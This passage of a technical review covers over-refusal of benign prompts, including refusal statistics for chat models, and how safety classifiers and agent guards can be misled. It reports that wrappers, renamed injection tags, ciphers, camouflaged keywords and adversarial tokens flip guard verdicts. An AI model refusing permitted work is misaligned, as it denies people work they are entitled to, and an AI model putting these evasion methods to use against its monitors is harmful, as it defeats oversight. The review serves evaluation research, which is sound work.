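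| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Source of the prompts | Pairs that share a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 200 | Researchers | Most |
| XSB | 340 | 240 | Language models, with corrections by hand | Some |
| OKTest | 300 | None | GPT-4, with checks by hand | None |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | 600 | Mixtral | None by design |
| OVERBENCH | 450,000 | None | GPT-4o-mini | None |

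### Harmful requests without trigger words

Harmful prompts that closely resemble harmless ones measure only part of under-refusal. XSTest's harmful contrast prompts keep the sensitive word, so they cannot show whether a model complies with harmful requests worded neutrally. Röttger and colleagues say that these prompts mainly validate the results on harmless questions and are not a comprehensive test of safety.

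*SORRY-Bench* (2024) is a benchmark for under-refusal. It applies 20 kinds of linguistic change to harmful requests, including changes of phrasing, dialect and formatting, and these substantially alter how often models refuse. Changes that leave a request equally harmful serve as invariance tests, which reveal more about reliance on surface cues than a total score on a fixed list of harmful prompts. However, the changes usually alter many tokens at once, so they do not show which word changed the model's response.

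### Are the harmless prompts really harmless?

The more closely a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one, the more likely people are to disagree about its label. One prompt that OR-Bench labels harmless asks for legitimate ways to protect assets "from being discovered". The person asking might fear thieves or be hiding money from creditors.

Cui and colleagues compared their three-model vote with expert labels. The vote correctly passed 96 percent of harmless prompts but also passed 16 percent of harmful ones. If 10 percent of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote, which Cui and colleagues consider an upper limit, the harmful share afterwards would be:

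(0.10 × 0.16) / (0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.16) = 1.8%

In a set of 80,000 prompts, 1.8 percent is about 1,450 harmful prompts, more than all of Hard-1K. Hard-1K consists of prompts that models refused, and models tend to refuse harmful prompts, so its share of harmful prompts is probably higher than 1.8 percent. The share is unlikely to be very high, because GPT-4o refused only 6.7 percent of the subset and Llama 3.1 70B only 3.0 percent. Still, when a cautious model refuses a Hard-1K prompt, the prompt may be mislabelled.

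The multi-turn version of XSB has a more serious problem of this kind. It consists of 30 scenarios, such as a debate for an ethics course, with 20 prompts each. Every prompt is harmless within its scenario, but many would be harmful outside it. According to Yuan and colleagues, the model receives the scenario only with the first prompt. After that, it gets the new prompt and up to four of its own previous replies. By the twentieth prompt, the model may no longer have any of the context that made the request harmless. Qwen2-VL refused about 70 percent of these prompts on average, and some of those refusals may have been right given the context it had.

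### Saturation, contamination and selection

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that it no longer distinguishes between them. XSTest became saturated quickly. Llama 3 70B, released less than a year later, answered nearly all of its 250 harmless questions. This doesn't prove that the model has stopped relying on individual words, since it could handle every word in XSTest and still refuse harmless questions that contain others. Röttger and colleagues describe XSTest as having "negative predictive power", which means that failures reveal a weakness but good results do not establish a general strength.

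Contamination can also raise a model's score. If a developer trains on a public benchmark or on close copies of it, the score rises without a matching improvement on other prompts. Pu and colleagues give this as a reason to generate new prompts for each model. They present it as a general risk and do not show that any particular model had trained on XSTest or OR-Bench. OVERBENCH's prompts can also leak into training data once published, so researchers must keep generating new ones to avoid contamination.

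Developers can avoid both problems by keeping their test prompts private, as Meta did when it replaced XSTest with a non-public set for Llama 3. A developer can then measure whether a new model refuses less than its predecessor on the same prompts, but the results cannot be compared between companies because each company chooses its own prompts and definition of a refusal.

Hard subsets delay saturation but inflate refusal rates, because they contain only prompts that some models have already refused. Claude 2.1 refused 73 percent of the full OR-Bench set and 99.8 percent of Hard-1K. Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as the better guide to normal use. Even that set consists entirely of prompts written to provoke refusals, so neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would be refused.

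### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

Labelling replies by hand is slow, so most large benchmarks use software. The simplest method looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". When someone asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, it began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster. The phrase matcher counted this as a refusal because it relied on a surface cue, the same fault it was meant to measure in models.

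Röttger and colleagues compared their hand labels with those from a phrase matcher and from GPT-4 as a judge. For Llama 2 with its original system prompt, people labelled 38 percent of replies to harmless questions as full refusals and 21.6 percent as partial refusals. The phrase matcher, which does not distinguish the two, labelled 48.4 percent as refusals, and GPT-4 labelled 30.4 percent as full and 5.6 percent as partial refusals. For Llama 2 without a system prompt, GPT-4 labelled 72.5 percent of replies to harmful questions as full refusals, while people labelled 97.5 percent that way. Both automatic methods still roughly agreed with the hand labels on which models refused most.

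Later checks found smaller errors. Cui and colleagues report that phrase matching and GPT-4 differed by 2.4 percentage points for one model and 1.2 for another. Pu and colleagues checked 500 replies by hand and found that their combination of phrase matching and GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 94 percent and a recall of 91 percent at detecting refusals. Errors of this size hardly matter when comparing refusal rates of 10 and 60 percent, but they could easily hide the effect of a single word, particularly if the edit also changes the model's opening phrases.

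### RefusalBench and the problem with raw refusal rates

Newer models still differ greatly on specialised requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on prompts about protein design. (It is unrelated to the EACL 2026 benchmark of the same name.) The 141 prompts form 47 bundles of three. The prompts in a bundle ask for the same kind of task, but each targets a protein from a different risk tier. The benign target is a human protein. The borderline target comes from an organism that requires a high-security laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use target is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled organisms.

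Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt to each model five times at temperature 0.7, with a short system prompt that described the model as a biology research assistant. Three judge models from companies whose models were not tested sorted most of the replies into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive. A two-judge panel sorted the replies from one batch of models added late. Refusal rates, which combine direct and indirect refusals, ranged across all 19 models from 0.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Kimi K2.6.

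Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J to measure how well a model distinguishes the tiers. J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign prompts. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign one, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. The researchers also wrote 15 control prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no legitimate research context. The last column of the table uses the refusal rate on these prompts in place of the dual-use rate.

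| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J, dual-use | J, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
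| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 ranks first by overall refusal rate, although it barely distinguishes between the tiers. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh but has the highest J. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved almost exactly like Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 had a higher refusal rate and a worse result. It consistently refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of them were benign. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the additional refusals could not improve the results on that tier.

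J equals a + b − 1 in the calculation for pairs, so it gives the minimum share of pairs that a model gets right. Grok 4.20 answered 97 percent of benign prompts and refused 81.7 percent of dual-use ones. If we pair its replies within each bundle, it got both right in 79 to 82 percent of pairs. For Kimi K2.6, the range is only 4 to 8.5 percent.

Refusing dual-use prompts is debatable because they describe legitimate research. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused few of them but 96 percent of the control prompts, so its J goes from poor to one of the best when computed on the control prompts instead. GPT-5.4 Mini moves the other way. The main conclusion holds under both measures, since Grok 4.20 stays at the top and Kimi K2.6 near the bottom. But the control set has only 15 prompts, and the J computed from it is less informative about difficult cases.

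The rates also depend on how researchers treat partial compliance, when a model does part of the task but leaves out important elements or adds heavy caveats. Gemini 3.1 Pro partially complied with 64.3 percent of the dual-use prompts. Counting those replies as refusals would raise its refusal rate from 17 to 81 percent, almost the same as Grok's. A partial answer may be a careful response or a dangerous one with a disclaimer, and one can tell which only by reading it. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 31,920 harmless health prompts, therefore also scores whether a model gives useful, high-level guidance without harmful detail.

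The refusal rates for Anthropic's models may reflect a separate filter more than the chat model. All of their refusals on the control prompts were returned as content-filter blocks, and the judges attributed 99.8 percent of their refusals in the main test to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues therefore interpret the rates as a property of Anthropic's whole service.

On benign human proteins, the Anthropic models refused 10 percent of requests to predict a structure but 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme. A filter that looked only for the names of dangerous organisms would not produce this difference. Weidener and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a policy based on how directly a task could lead to harm. But words that describe the task could also cause the difference, and the team acknowledges that it did not test this by removing keywords or rephrasing the prompts.

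The bundles cannot settle the question either, because they aren't minimal pairs. In the published sample, the prompts also differ in phrasing, in the software they name and in how strongly the designed protein should bind. The target alone determines the tier, so a filter that passed human proteins and blocked all others would get a nearly perfect J without using any information about what the user wanted to do.

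### Shortcuts in tests of agent guards

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for crude rules of this sort in benchmarks for guards that supervise AI agents. Such a guard reads an action an agent is about to take, such as sending a message, and allows or blocks it. They first checked whether a simple cue predicts the benchmark's labels, then whether the guard's decisions correlate with the cue, and finally whether the decisions change when someone edits only the cue.

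Simple cues predicted the labels well. In LinuxArena, where agents work on live software, a randomly chosen attack had a shorter average command length than a randomly chosen honest run 91 percent of the time. In AgentDojo-Traj, a table listing the usual label for each tool scored 0.90 on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The score fell to 0.50 on a domain the table did not cover, such as banking or travel. In AgentHarm-Traj, calling every action unsafe gave an F1 score of 0.84 because 72 percent of the actions were unsafe.

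These findings don't show that a guard uses the cues, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined a tag containing the word "INFORMATION", which AgentDojo's attack templates put around malicious text. The tag appeared in the records of all 352 unsafe actions and 321 of the 868 safe ones. Among safe actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5 percent of those with the tag and 0.4 percent of those without it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference between these two rates was 10.5 percentage points.

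They then selected 64 actions with the tag, half of them safe, and edited the records. One edit renamed the tag to "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT", another replaced the tool's name with a meaningless code, and a placebo edit changed only the spacing. Each guard judged every version three times.

| Edit | Change in blocking, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Change in blocking, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Tag renamed | −8.3 points | 0.0 points |
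| Tool name replaced by a code | +11.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Placebo | −1.6 points | +1.0 points |

Haiku blocked every unsafe action in every version, so all of the changes in accuracy came from safe actions. Renaming the tag raised Haiku's measured accuracy from 73 to 82 percent, while replacing the tool names lowered it to 62 percent. Both effects remained after subtracting the placebo effect. They do not prove that Haiku used a shortcut, because the new tag describes the source of the text more explicitly and a coded tool name may make an action harder to assess. No independent readers checked that the edited records were equivalent.

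The experiment also shows that the correlations overstated the tag's effect. Among safe actions, renaming the tag reduced Haiku's blocking by 17 points, far less than the 74-point gap between records with and without the tag. Renaming it had no measurable effect on Luna, so Luna's gap probably came from other differences between the records.

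## Rewording experiments on safety classifiers

A classifier that responded only to meaning would give every faithful paraphrase of a text the same label. Researchers who have paraphrased texts to test safety classifiers report that the label changed in anywhere from zero to over 80 percent of cases. Much of that range comes from differences in what they reworded and how they counted the changes. A paraphrase usually changes many words at once, so unlike a test for bias towards particular keywords, it cannot show which word changed the label.

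### Paraphrased responses

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models that judge a chat model's responses. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for research on toxic language. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, wrote the responses, paraphrased them, and filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. Each guard scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5.

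Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original responses by score into an unsafe band (up to 0.25), a safe band (from 0.75), and an ambiguous band between them. A response counts as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets the opposite verdict. The last column of the table shows the results for safe-band responses paraphrased in odd styles, such as legalese and pirate talk.

| Guard model | Unsafe band | Ambiguous band | Safe band | Safe band, odd styles |
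|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 13.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 18.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 49.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 9.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 11.5% |

High flip rates in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, because those scores start near the threshold. The unsafe band is more troubling because between 36 and 75 percent of its responses flipped, even though scores of 0.25 or lower have to rise by at least 1.1 log-odds to reach 0.5. A guard that confidently blocks one wording of a harmful response may therefore pass another.

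The unsafe band is probably small, though. A flip rate of 0.06 percent is possible only with more than 1,500 responses in the safe band, while the rates in the unsafe band look like fractions of small numbers (35.71 percent is 5 in 14). If a guard rarely gives low scores, a low score is partly due to chance in the exact wording, and almost any rewording will score higher. This regression to the mean would produce some flips out of the unsafe band even if the guard were only slightly sensitive to wording.

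Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. Llama Guard 3 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90, but the second sentence allows authorised people in. Other flips are harder to explain by a change in meaning. A proposal to shut mentally disabled people away from society scored 0.26, and a politer version that recommended separating them for their own protection scored 0.87. The politer version adds a benevolent motive but still proposes to exclude the same people.

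To check the filter, Pinneri and Louizos ran it on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64 percent of the pairs it accepted were very similar according to those ratings. That is probably too pessimistic for the actual paraphrases, because only a quarter of the test pairs were very similar in the first place. The filter accepted 57 percent of the very similar pairs and 10 percent of the others. If 70 percent of Qwen's paraphrases were faithful, then the faithful share after filtering would be:

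(0.70 × 0.57) / (0.70 × 0.57 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 93%

This assumes that an unfaithful paraphrase is as easy to detect as a dissimilar pair in the test. The paraphrase is probably harder to detect because it still closely resembles the original.

Two smaller sets of paraphrases avoid this problem because people wrote and checked them. One set contains ways to decline a request, and the other contains ways to agree with the user. The guards scored these sentences as responses to various prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average score of 0.976, but after at least one prompt the sentence scored 0.99 lower than a standard refusal. Declining to answer is safe whatever the prompt, so a drop that large is an error. An unusual refusal may lack the stock phrases that guard models have learned to associate with safe responses.

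### How the counting rule raises the flip rate

Since one flip is enough for a response to count as flipped, the rate rises with the number of paraphrases. If each of n paraphrases flips independently with probability q, the share of responses with at least one flip is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A guard that gives 95 percent of paraphrases the same verdict as the original can have a flip rate of about 40 percent, if the flip rate is the share of prompts for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. With ten paraphrases per prompt, each with an independent 5 percent chance of changing the verdict, that share is 1 − 0.95¹⁰.

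We can also estimate the chance that a single paraphrase flips from the share of responses with at least one flip. Assuming ten independent paraphrases per response, Llama Guard 3 8B's rate of 50 percent in the unsafe band corresponds to a 6.7 percent chance per paraphrase, and its 83 percent in the ambiguous band corresponds to 16 percent. Real flips are not independent, because some responses are so close to the threshold that most of their paraphrases flip, while other responses never flip. Without the independence assumption, a rate of 50 percent with ten paraphrases could mean that anywhere from 5 to 50 percent of individual paraphrases flipped.

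Counting a response as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict can be useful, because someone who wants to get a harmful text past a filter needs only one wording that works. The filter's operator may therefore care more about the worst paraphrase than the average one. But the rule also magnifies mistakes in the paraphrases. If 7 percent of paraphrases are unfaithful, about half of all sets of ten contain at least one, and if an unfaithful paraphrase changes the verdict, the whole response counts as flipped.

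The headline averages in *Guarding the Meaning* add a second distortion by weighting the safe, ambiguous and unsafe bands equally, however many responses each contains. Llama Guard 3 8B's average flip rate of 44.5 percent is the plain mean of 0.25 percent for the safe band, 83.3 for the ambiguous band and 50 for the unsafe band. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses were in the safe band, 60 in the ambiguous band and 40 in the unsafe band. About 72 of them, or 7 percent, would flip. The averages are therefore a poor estimate of how often rewording changes a verdict, but they are still useful for comparing a guard before and after training. Pinneri and Louizos use them to show that training on paraphrase sets reduces flips.

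Even the flip rate within a band depends on how the guard's scores are distributed. Pinneri and Louizos applied temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by a positive constant, to the untrained guards. This cannot change a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because it preserves the sign of the log-odds, but ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous band fell from 50 to 3 percent. With a constant of 5, for example, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69 and moves from the safe band to the ambiguous one. The same paraphrases flipped as before, but many stable responses moved into the ambiguous band in this way and lowered its flip rate. A difference between two guards' flip rates in this band may therefore reflect their confidence more than their sensitivity to wording.

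### Reworded requests to AI agents

A later experiment found much smaller effects. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on the 1,220 agent actions they had also used to study the "INFORMATION" tag. These guards read the user's request, the record of what the agent has done so far, and the action it is about to take. The researchers reworded only the request and kept the record, the action and its label identical to the byte, so the correct verdict could not change.

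The researchers prepared six English versions of each of the 58 requests in the dataset. One had typing errors in 8 percent of the eligible words. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote four others: one with different vocabulary, one terse, one long and polite, and one casual. A person wrote the sixth. Every version had to keep details such as dates, amounts and file names, and none could add urgency or permission. Two language models compared the new versions with the originals, and a person read all of them.

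To measure noise, Demirkiran and Ernstberger made a placebo version that differed only in spacing, and they ran the commercially hosted guards three times at temperature zero. They then subtracted each guard's placebo flip rate from its flip rate under rewording. The table shows the results for ten guards, averaged over the six rewordings and the translations that each guard received.

| Guard | Placebo flip rate | Excess, English rewording | Excess, translation |
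|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2% | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.7% | +0.6 | Not tested |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8% | +1.4 | +3.9 |
| TS-Guard | 4.5% | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Safiron | 0.4% | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| AgentDoG | 2.4% | +1.8 | +4.3 |
| ShieldAgent | 1.6% | +3.5 | +7.7 |

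Averaged over the six rewordings, no general-purpose model's flip rate exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points. Two of the last four guards in the table, which were trained specifically to supervise agents, exceeded theirs by more than that. But the long, polite version alone raised Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's flip rate 2.3 points above its placebo rate. Typing errors, the edit closest to a single-token change, raised no guard's rate by more than 1.1 points.

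Rewording changed between 12 and 15 percent of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, more than for any other guard, but the placebo, which changed only the spaces, had almost the same effect. Without the placebo, gpt-oss-120b would rank as the guard most sensitive to rewording.

A change of style can shift error rates even when it flips few verdicts, because it may push verdicts in one direction, while noise changes them in both. The long, polite requests lowered Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's false positive rate by 4.8 points, making it more lenient, but raised Qwen 3.5 9B's by 3 points, making it stricter.

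Translation had a larger effect on nearly every guard whose verdicts changed at all. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average excess rose from 1.5 points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. A few requests accounted for most of these flips. When the researchers translated one request for a hotel recommendation into Turkish, TS-Guard went from blocking 12 percent of the 26 associated actions to blocking 92 percent. Averaging over 1,220 actions obscures such cases. Those actions also come from only 58 distinct requests, so the published intervals probably understate the uncertainty.

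The guards' verdicts may also have depended little on the request, which was the text that changed. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. It evidently based its verdicts on the agent's record and the proposed action, so rewording the request could hardly have affected them. In about 60 percent of the cases, the record repeated most of the request's content words. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how the wording of a text affects a guard's verdict on it.

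### Why both results can be right

The two studies measure different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. One reports flip rates of 50 and 83 percent, while the other reports an excess of at most 1.4 points for general-purpose models.

| | Pinneri and Louizos | Demirkiran and Ernstberger |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded text | The response under judgment | The request, with the action unchanged |
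| Unit of count | Responses with at least one flip | Individual verdicts |
| Grouping | By the original score | All cases together |
| Noise | Not subtracted | Placebo flip rate subtracted |
| Guards | Six open models from 2024 | 19 guards, mostly newer |

Different counting methods could explain most of the difference. If 900 responses fall in the safe band, 60 in the ambiguous band and 40 in the unsafe band, as in the example above, and each response has ten independent paraphrases, Llama Guard 3 8B's rates imply that about 1.3 percent of individual verdicts flip. That is close to 1.4 points, the largest excess that English rewording produced in any general-purpose model in the agent study. The band sizes and the number of paraphrases are invented, so this only shows that the two results could be compatible.

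Noise matters more when one flip across several edits is enough to count an action. If gpt-oss-120b's placebo flips were independent, six placebo edits, none containing a word, would flip at least one verdict for 56 percent of the actions. In practice, noise clusters on borderline cases, so the actual figure would be lower, but still far above the 12.7 percent for a single placebo edit.

The next most important difference is probably the text being judged. When a guard judges a response, every changed word is part of its evidence, while an agent guard can often ignore the request. The age of the models could also matter, since rewording barely affected the strongest recent models in the agent study. The most sensitive guard, ShieldAgent, builds on the 2024 model Qwen 2.5, but it also had specialised training, so we can't tell whether its age or its training made it more sensitive. Testing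 the same guards with both methods would show how much each difference contributes.

### Rewording the policy

The wording of the policy a safety judge applies can also change its verdict. Weng and colleagues reworded the policy while leaving the agent's behaviour unchanged. In one case, an agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged this unsafe when the policy said "must not" but safe when it said "is prohibited from", although both phrases forbid the same thing.

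One such case is weak evidence about synonyms in general. The table shows how much more often verdicts flipped under equivalent rewrites than under reruns of the same prompt. The last column also includes syntax changes, such as active to passive voice.

| Judge | Flips between identical runs | Excess, synonyms | Excess, exceptions moved | Excess, all equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | −0.6 points | +2.7 points | +1.1 points |
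| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +1.1 | +6.4 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | +0.6 | +9.1 | +3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | +5.8 | +6.6 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Synonyms had a clear effect only on Gemini 3 Flash. Their average effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge in the example, was too small to distinguish from zero. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front affected Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2 more than any other equivalent rewrite did. Gemini's results are incomplete because 153 of its 735 comparisons lacked a readable verdict on the reworded policy. Counting all of these as flips would raise its overall excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

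Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date. These additions flipped 2.5 to 10.5 percent of the four smaller judges' verdicts, before any correction for noise. The flips mostly went from safe to unsafe, by seven to none for Haiku and nine to one for DeepSeek. Random noise would rarely be this lopsided, so the official-looking details probably made these judges stricter.

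The researchers then classified a flip as explainable if human labels for the case differed between a strict and a lenient standard, or if the rewrite had deliberately shifted the policy's emphasis. They classified it as unreasonable if the case was clear and the rewrite was equivalent. For the four smaller judges, 53 to 72 percent of flips were explainable and 18 to 43 percent were unreasonable. Moving an exception to the front might make it seem more important, so Weng and colleagues repeated the count without those rewrites, and the unreasonable share fell to 15 to 34 percent.

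These are shares of the flips, not of all verdicts, and they still include noise. GPT-5.6 Sol shows why this matters. It flipped no more often under equivalent rewrites than between identical runs, yet 31 percent of its flips count as unreasonable. Its test included 100 clear and 50 ambiguous cases with labels under both standards, and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent. If flips fell on these combinations completely at random, the unreasonable share would be:

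(100/150) × (3/5) = 40%

A share of 31 percent is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol reacts to wording, but Weng and colleagues still lower its overall reliability score because of that share. The excess flip rate on clear cases alone, which subtracts the noise, is a better measure. It was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and, excluding unreadable replies, about 6.5 for Gemini. All four rates are statistically significant, so ambiguous cases cannot explain the whole effect.

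A judge's sensitivity also depends on which policy it starts from. With a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess among the four smaller judges to the largest, 6.1 points, while Haiku's fell to 0.5. For any two judges, both flipped on less than a fifth of the cases where at least one did, so a list of words that mislead one judge may be of little use for predicting another's errors.

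### Unchanged replies with added sentences

Paraphrasing always leaves some doubt about whether the meaning has changed. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that doubt by leaving each reply unchanged and adding a fixed passage, called a wrapper, before or after it. Six wrappers were meant to make a harmful reply sound safe, and three to make a refusal sound dangerous. The test set had 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, all from public collections of attacks on chat models.

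Eight automatic judges labelled the replies with and without the wrappers. The flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that changed. Each judge also scored the same text three times, and the noise rate is the share of texts for which the three verdicts were not all the same.

| Judge | Highest flip rate for any wrapper | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 0.5% |
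| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Keyword filter | 100% | 0% |

The keyword filter, which Zhou and colleagues included as a baseline, looks only for refusal phrases. One wrapper made it label as unsafe every refusal it had previously classified correctly. The wrappers hardly affected most of the language models, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 each had a different serious weakness. The wrapper that flipped 12.3 percent of Llama Guard 4's verdicts on harmful replies flipped only 1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's.

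The noise rates come from three verdicts and the flip rates from two, so they are not quite comparable. If a judge calls a text unsafe with probability p, two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and three verdicts are not all the same with probability 3p(1 − p). Dividing the noise rate by 1.5 corrects for this. DeepSeek-Chat's noise rate falls from 4.8 percent to 3.2 percent, which is still close to its highest flip rate of 3.5 percent, so none of its flips are clearly distinguishable from noise.

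With eight judges and nine wrappers there are 72 combinations, and some will look significant by chance. Zhou and colleagues counted how many verdicts moved in each direction and applied McNemar's exact test. If a wrapper has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way. The probability that ten changes all go the same way is then:

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.002

They used Holm's method to correct for testing nine wrappers on each judge, multiplying the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, the next by eight and so on. Eight of the 72 wrapper-judge combinations remained significant, but in four of these the wrapper moved verdicts towards the correct label. The other four caused errors: one involved the keyword filter, one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama Guard 4.

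Under a stricter correction for all 72 combinations at once, a result of ten verdicts moved in one direction and none in the other would no longer be significant. Only one of the four improvements would remain significant, but all four harmful effects would, since the weakest had a result of 23 to none.

The test can miss an effect because it compares the directions of verdict changes and doesn't measure how many verdicts change overall. One wrapper moved 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on harmful replies from unsafe to safe and 5 the other way, a difference that is not significant. But the judge had been consistent on all 14 of those replies when it scored them repeatedly without the wrapper. A second test compared the flips with the variation across these repeated scorings and did find an effect. A wrapper can make a judge less reliable without clearly shifting its verdicts in one direction.

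The largest effects were mostly consistent across repeated scoring, so rescoring the replies corrected few of the mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues scored each wrapped reply three times and took the majority verdict, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell only from 19.9 to 18.2 percent. Llama Guard 4 made the same error all three times on 11.9 percent of the replies, close to its overall flip rate of 12.3 percent.

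Changing the instructions helped much more. GPT-4o-mini's general instructions already told it to judge content and not tone. Shorter instructions to ignore framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content reduced the flip rate for the most damaging wrapper from 19.9 to 1.7 percent. The model and the replies were the same, so the weakness depended largely on the wording of the judge's instructions.

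These flips may not reflect style alone, because the two wrappers that most misled GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 also made a new claim, for instance about the circumstances. Wrappers that changed only the tone flipped about 2 percent of verdicts for these two judges and at most 0.6 percent for the other language models. But a new claim does not remove harmful content from a reply. Two annotators labeled a sample that included 100 flips and confirmed 90 of them as judge errors. The other ten replies were mislabeled in the original dataset.

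### Deliberate disguises

The people who wrote these paraphrases and wrappers did not optimize them against a particular classifier. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 guard models under more adversarial conditions. Their simpler changes, which they call mutations, include typing errors, camouflaged keywords, ciphers and veiled expressions. They found that these mutations were enough to evade most of the models.

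This is compatible with the small effect of typing errors on agent guards, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger put the errors in a user's request and left the action being judged intact, whereas Bassani and Sanchez altered the input that the guard had to classify. Ciphers and veiled expressions can also hide the meaning from a model that is too weak to decode them. A filter that misses a cipher has failed, but this may be more because it lacks the ability to decode it than because it relies on surface cues.

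Security researchers have also found short strings that change classifiers' verdicts. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, a single adversarial token misled the guard models 44.5 percent of the time on average. Such tokens are chosen because they mislead classifiers, so the figure is a worst case and is of little use for estimating how often an ordinary word in an honest request would change the verdict.

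## One-word experiments on chat models

Zhang and colleagues avoided the main drawback of paraphrases by changing one word at a time in their prompts to eight open chat models. Five were Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and the other three were small models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. The researchers developed every procedure on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and repeated the main tests on the other seven.

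A separate language model labelled the replies, usually ten per prompt. A reply counts as a refusal if any sentence in it declines the request, even if a full answer follows. Evasive replies without such a sentence are not counted as refusals. When three judge models each labelled the same 250 replies twice, all six labels agreed on 98 percent of the replies.

### Adding an unrelated word

The first test used 130 harmful prompts that every model had answered at least twice in ten earlier tries. The researchers inserted one harm word, unrelated to the request, at the start, middle or end of the prompt. They also collected new replies to the unedited prompts, so luck in the earlier tries cannot explain the difference between replies to the edited and unedited prompts.

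| Model | Refusal, unedited | Rise, word at start | Rise, word in middle | Rise, word at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10% | +2 points | 0 points | +10 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22% | +21 | +12 | +38 |
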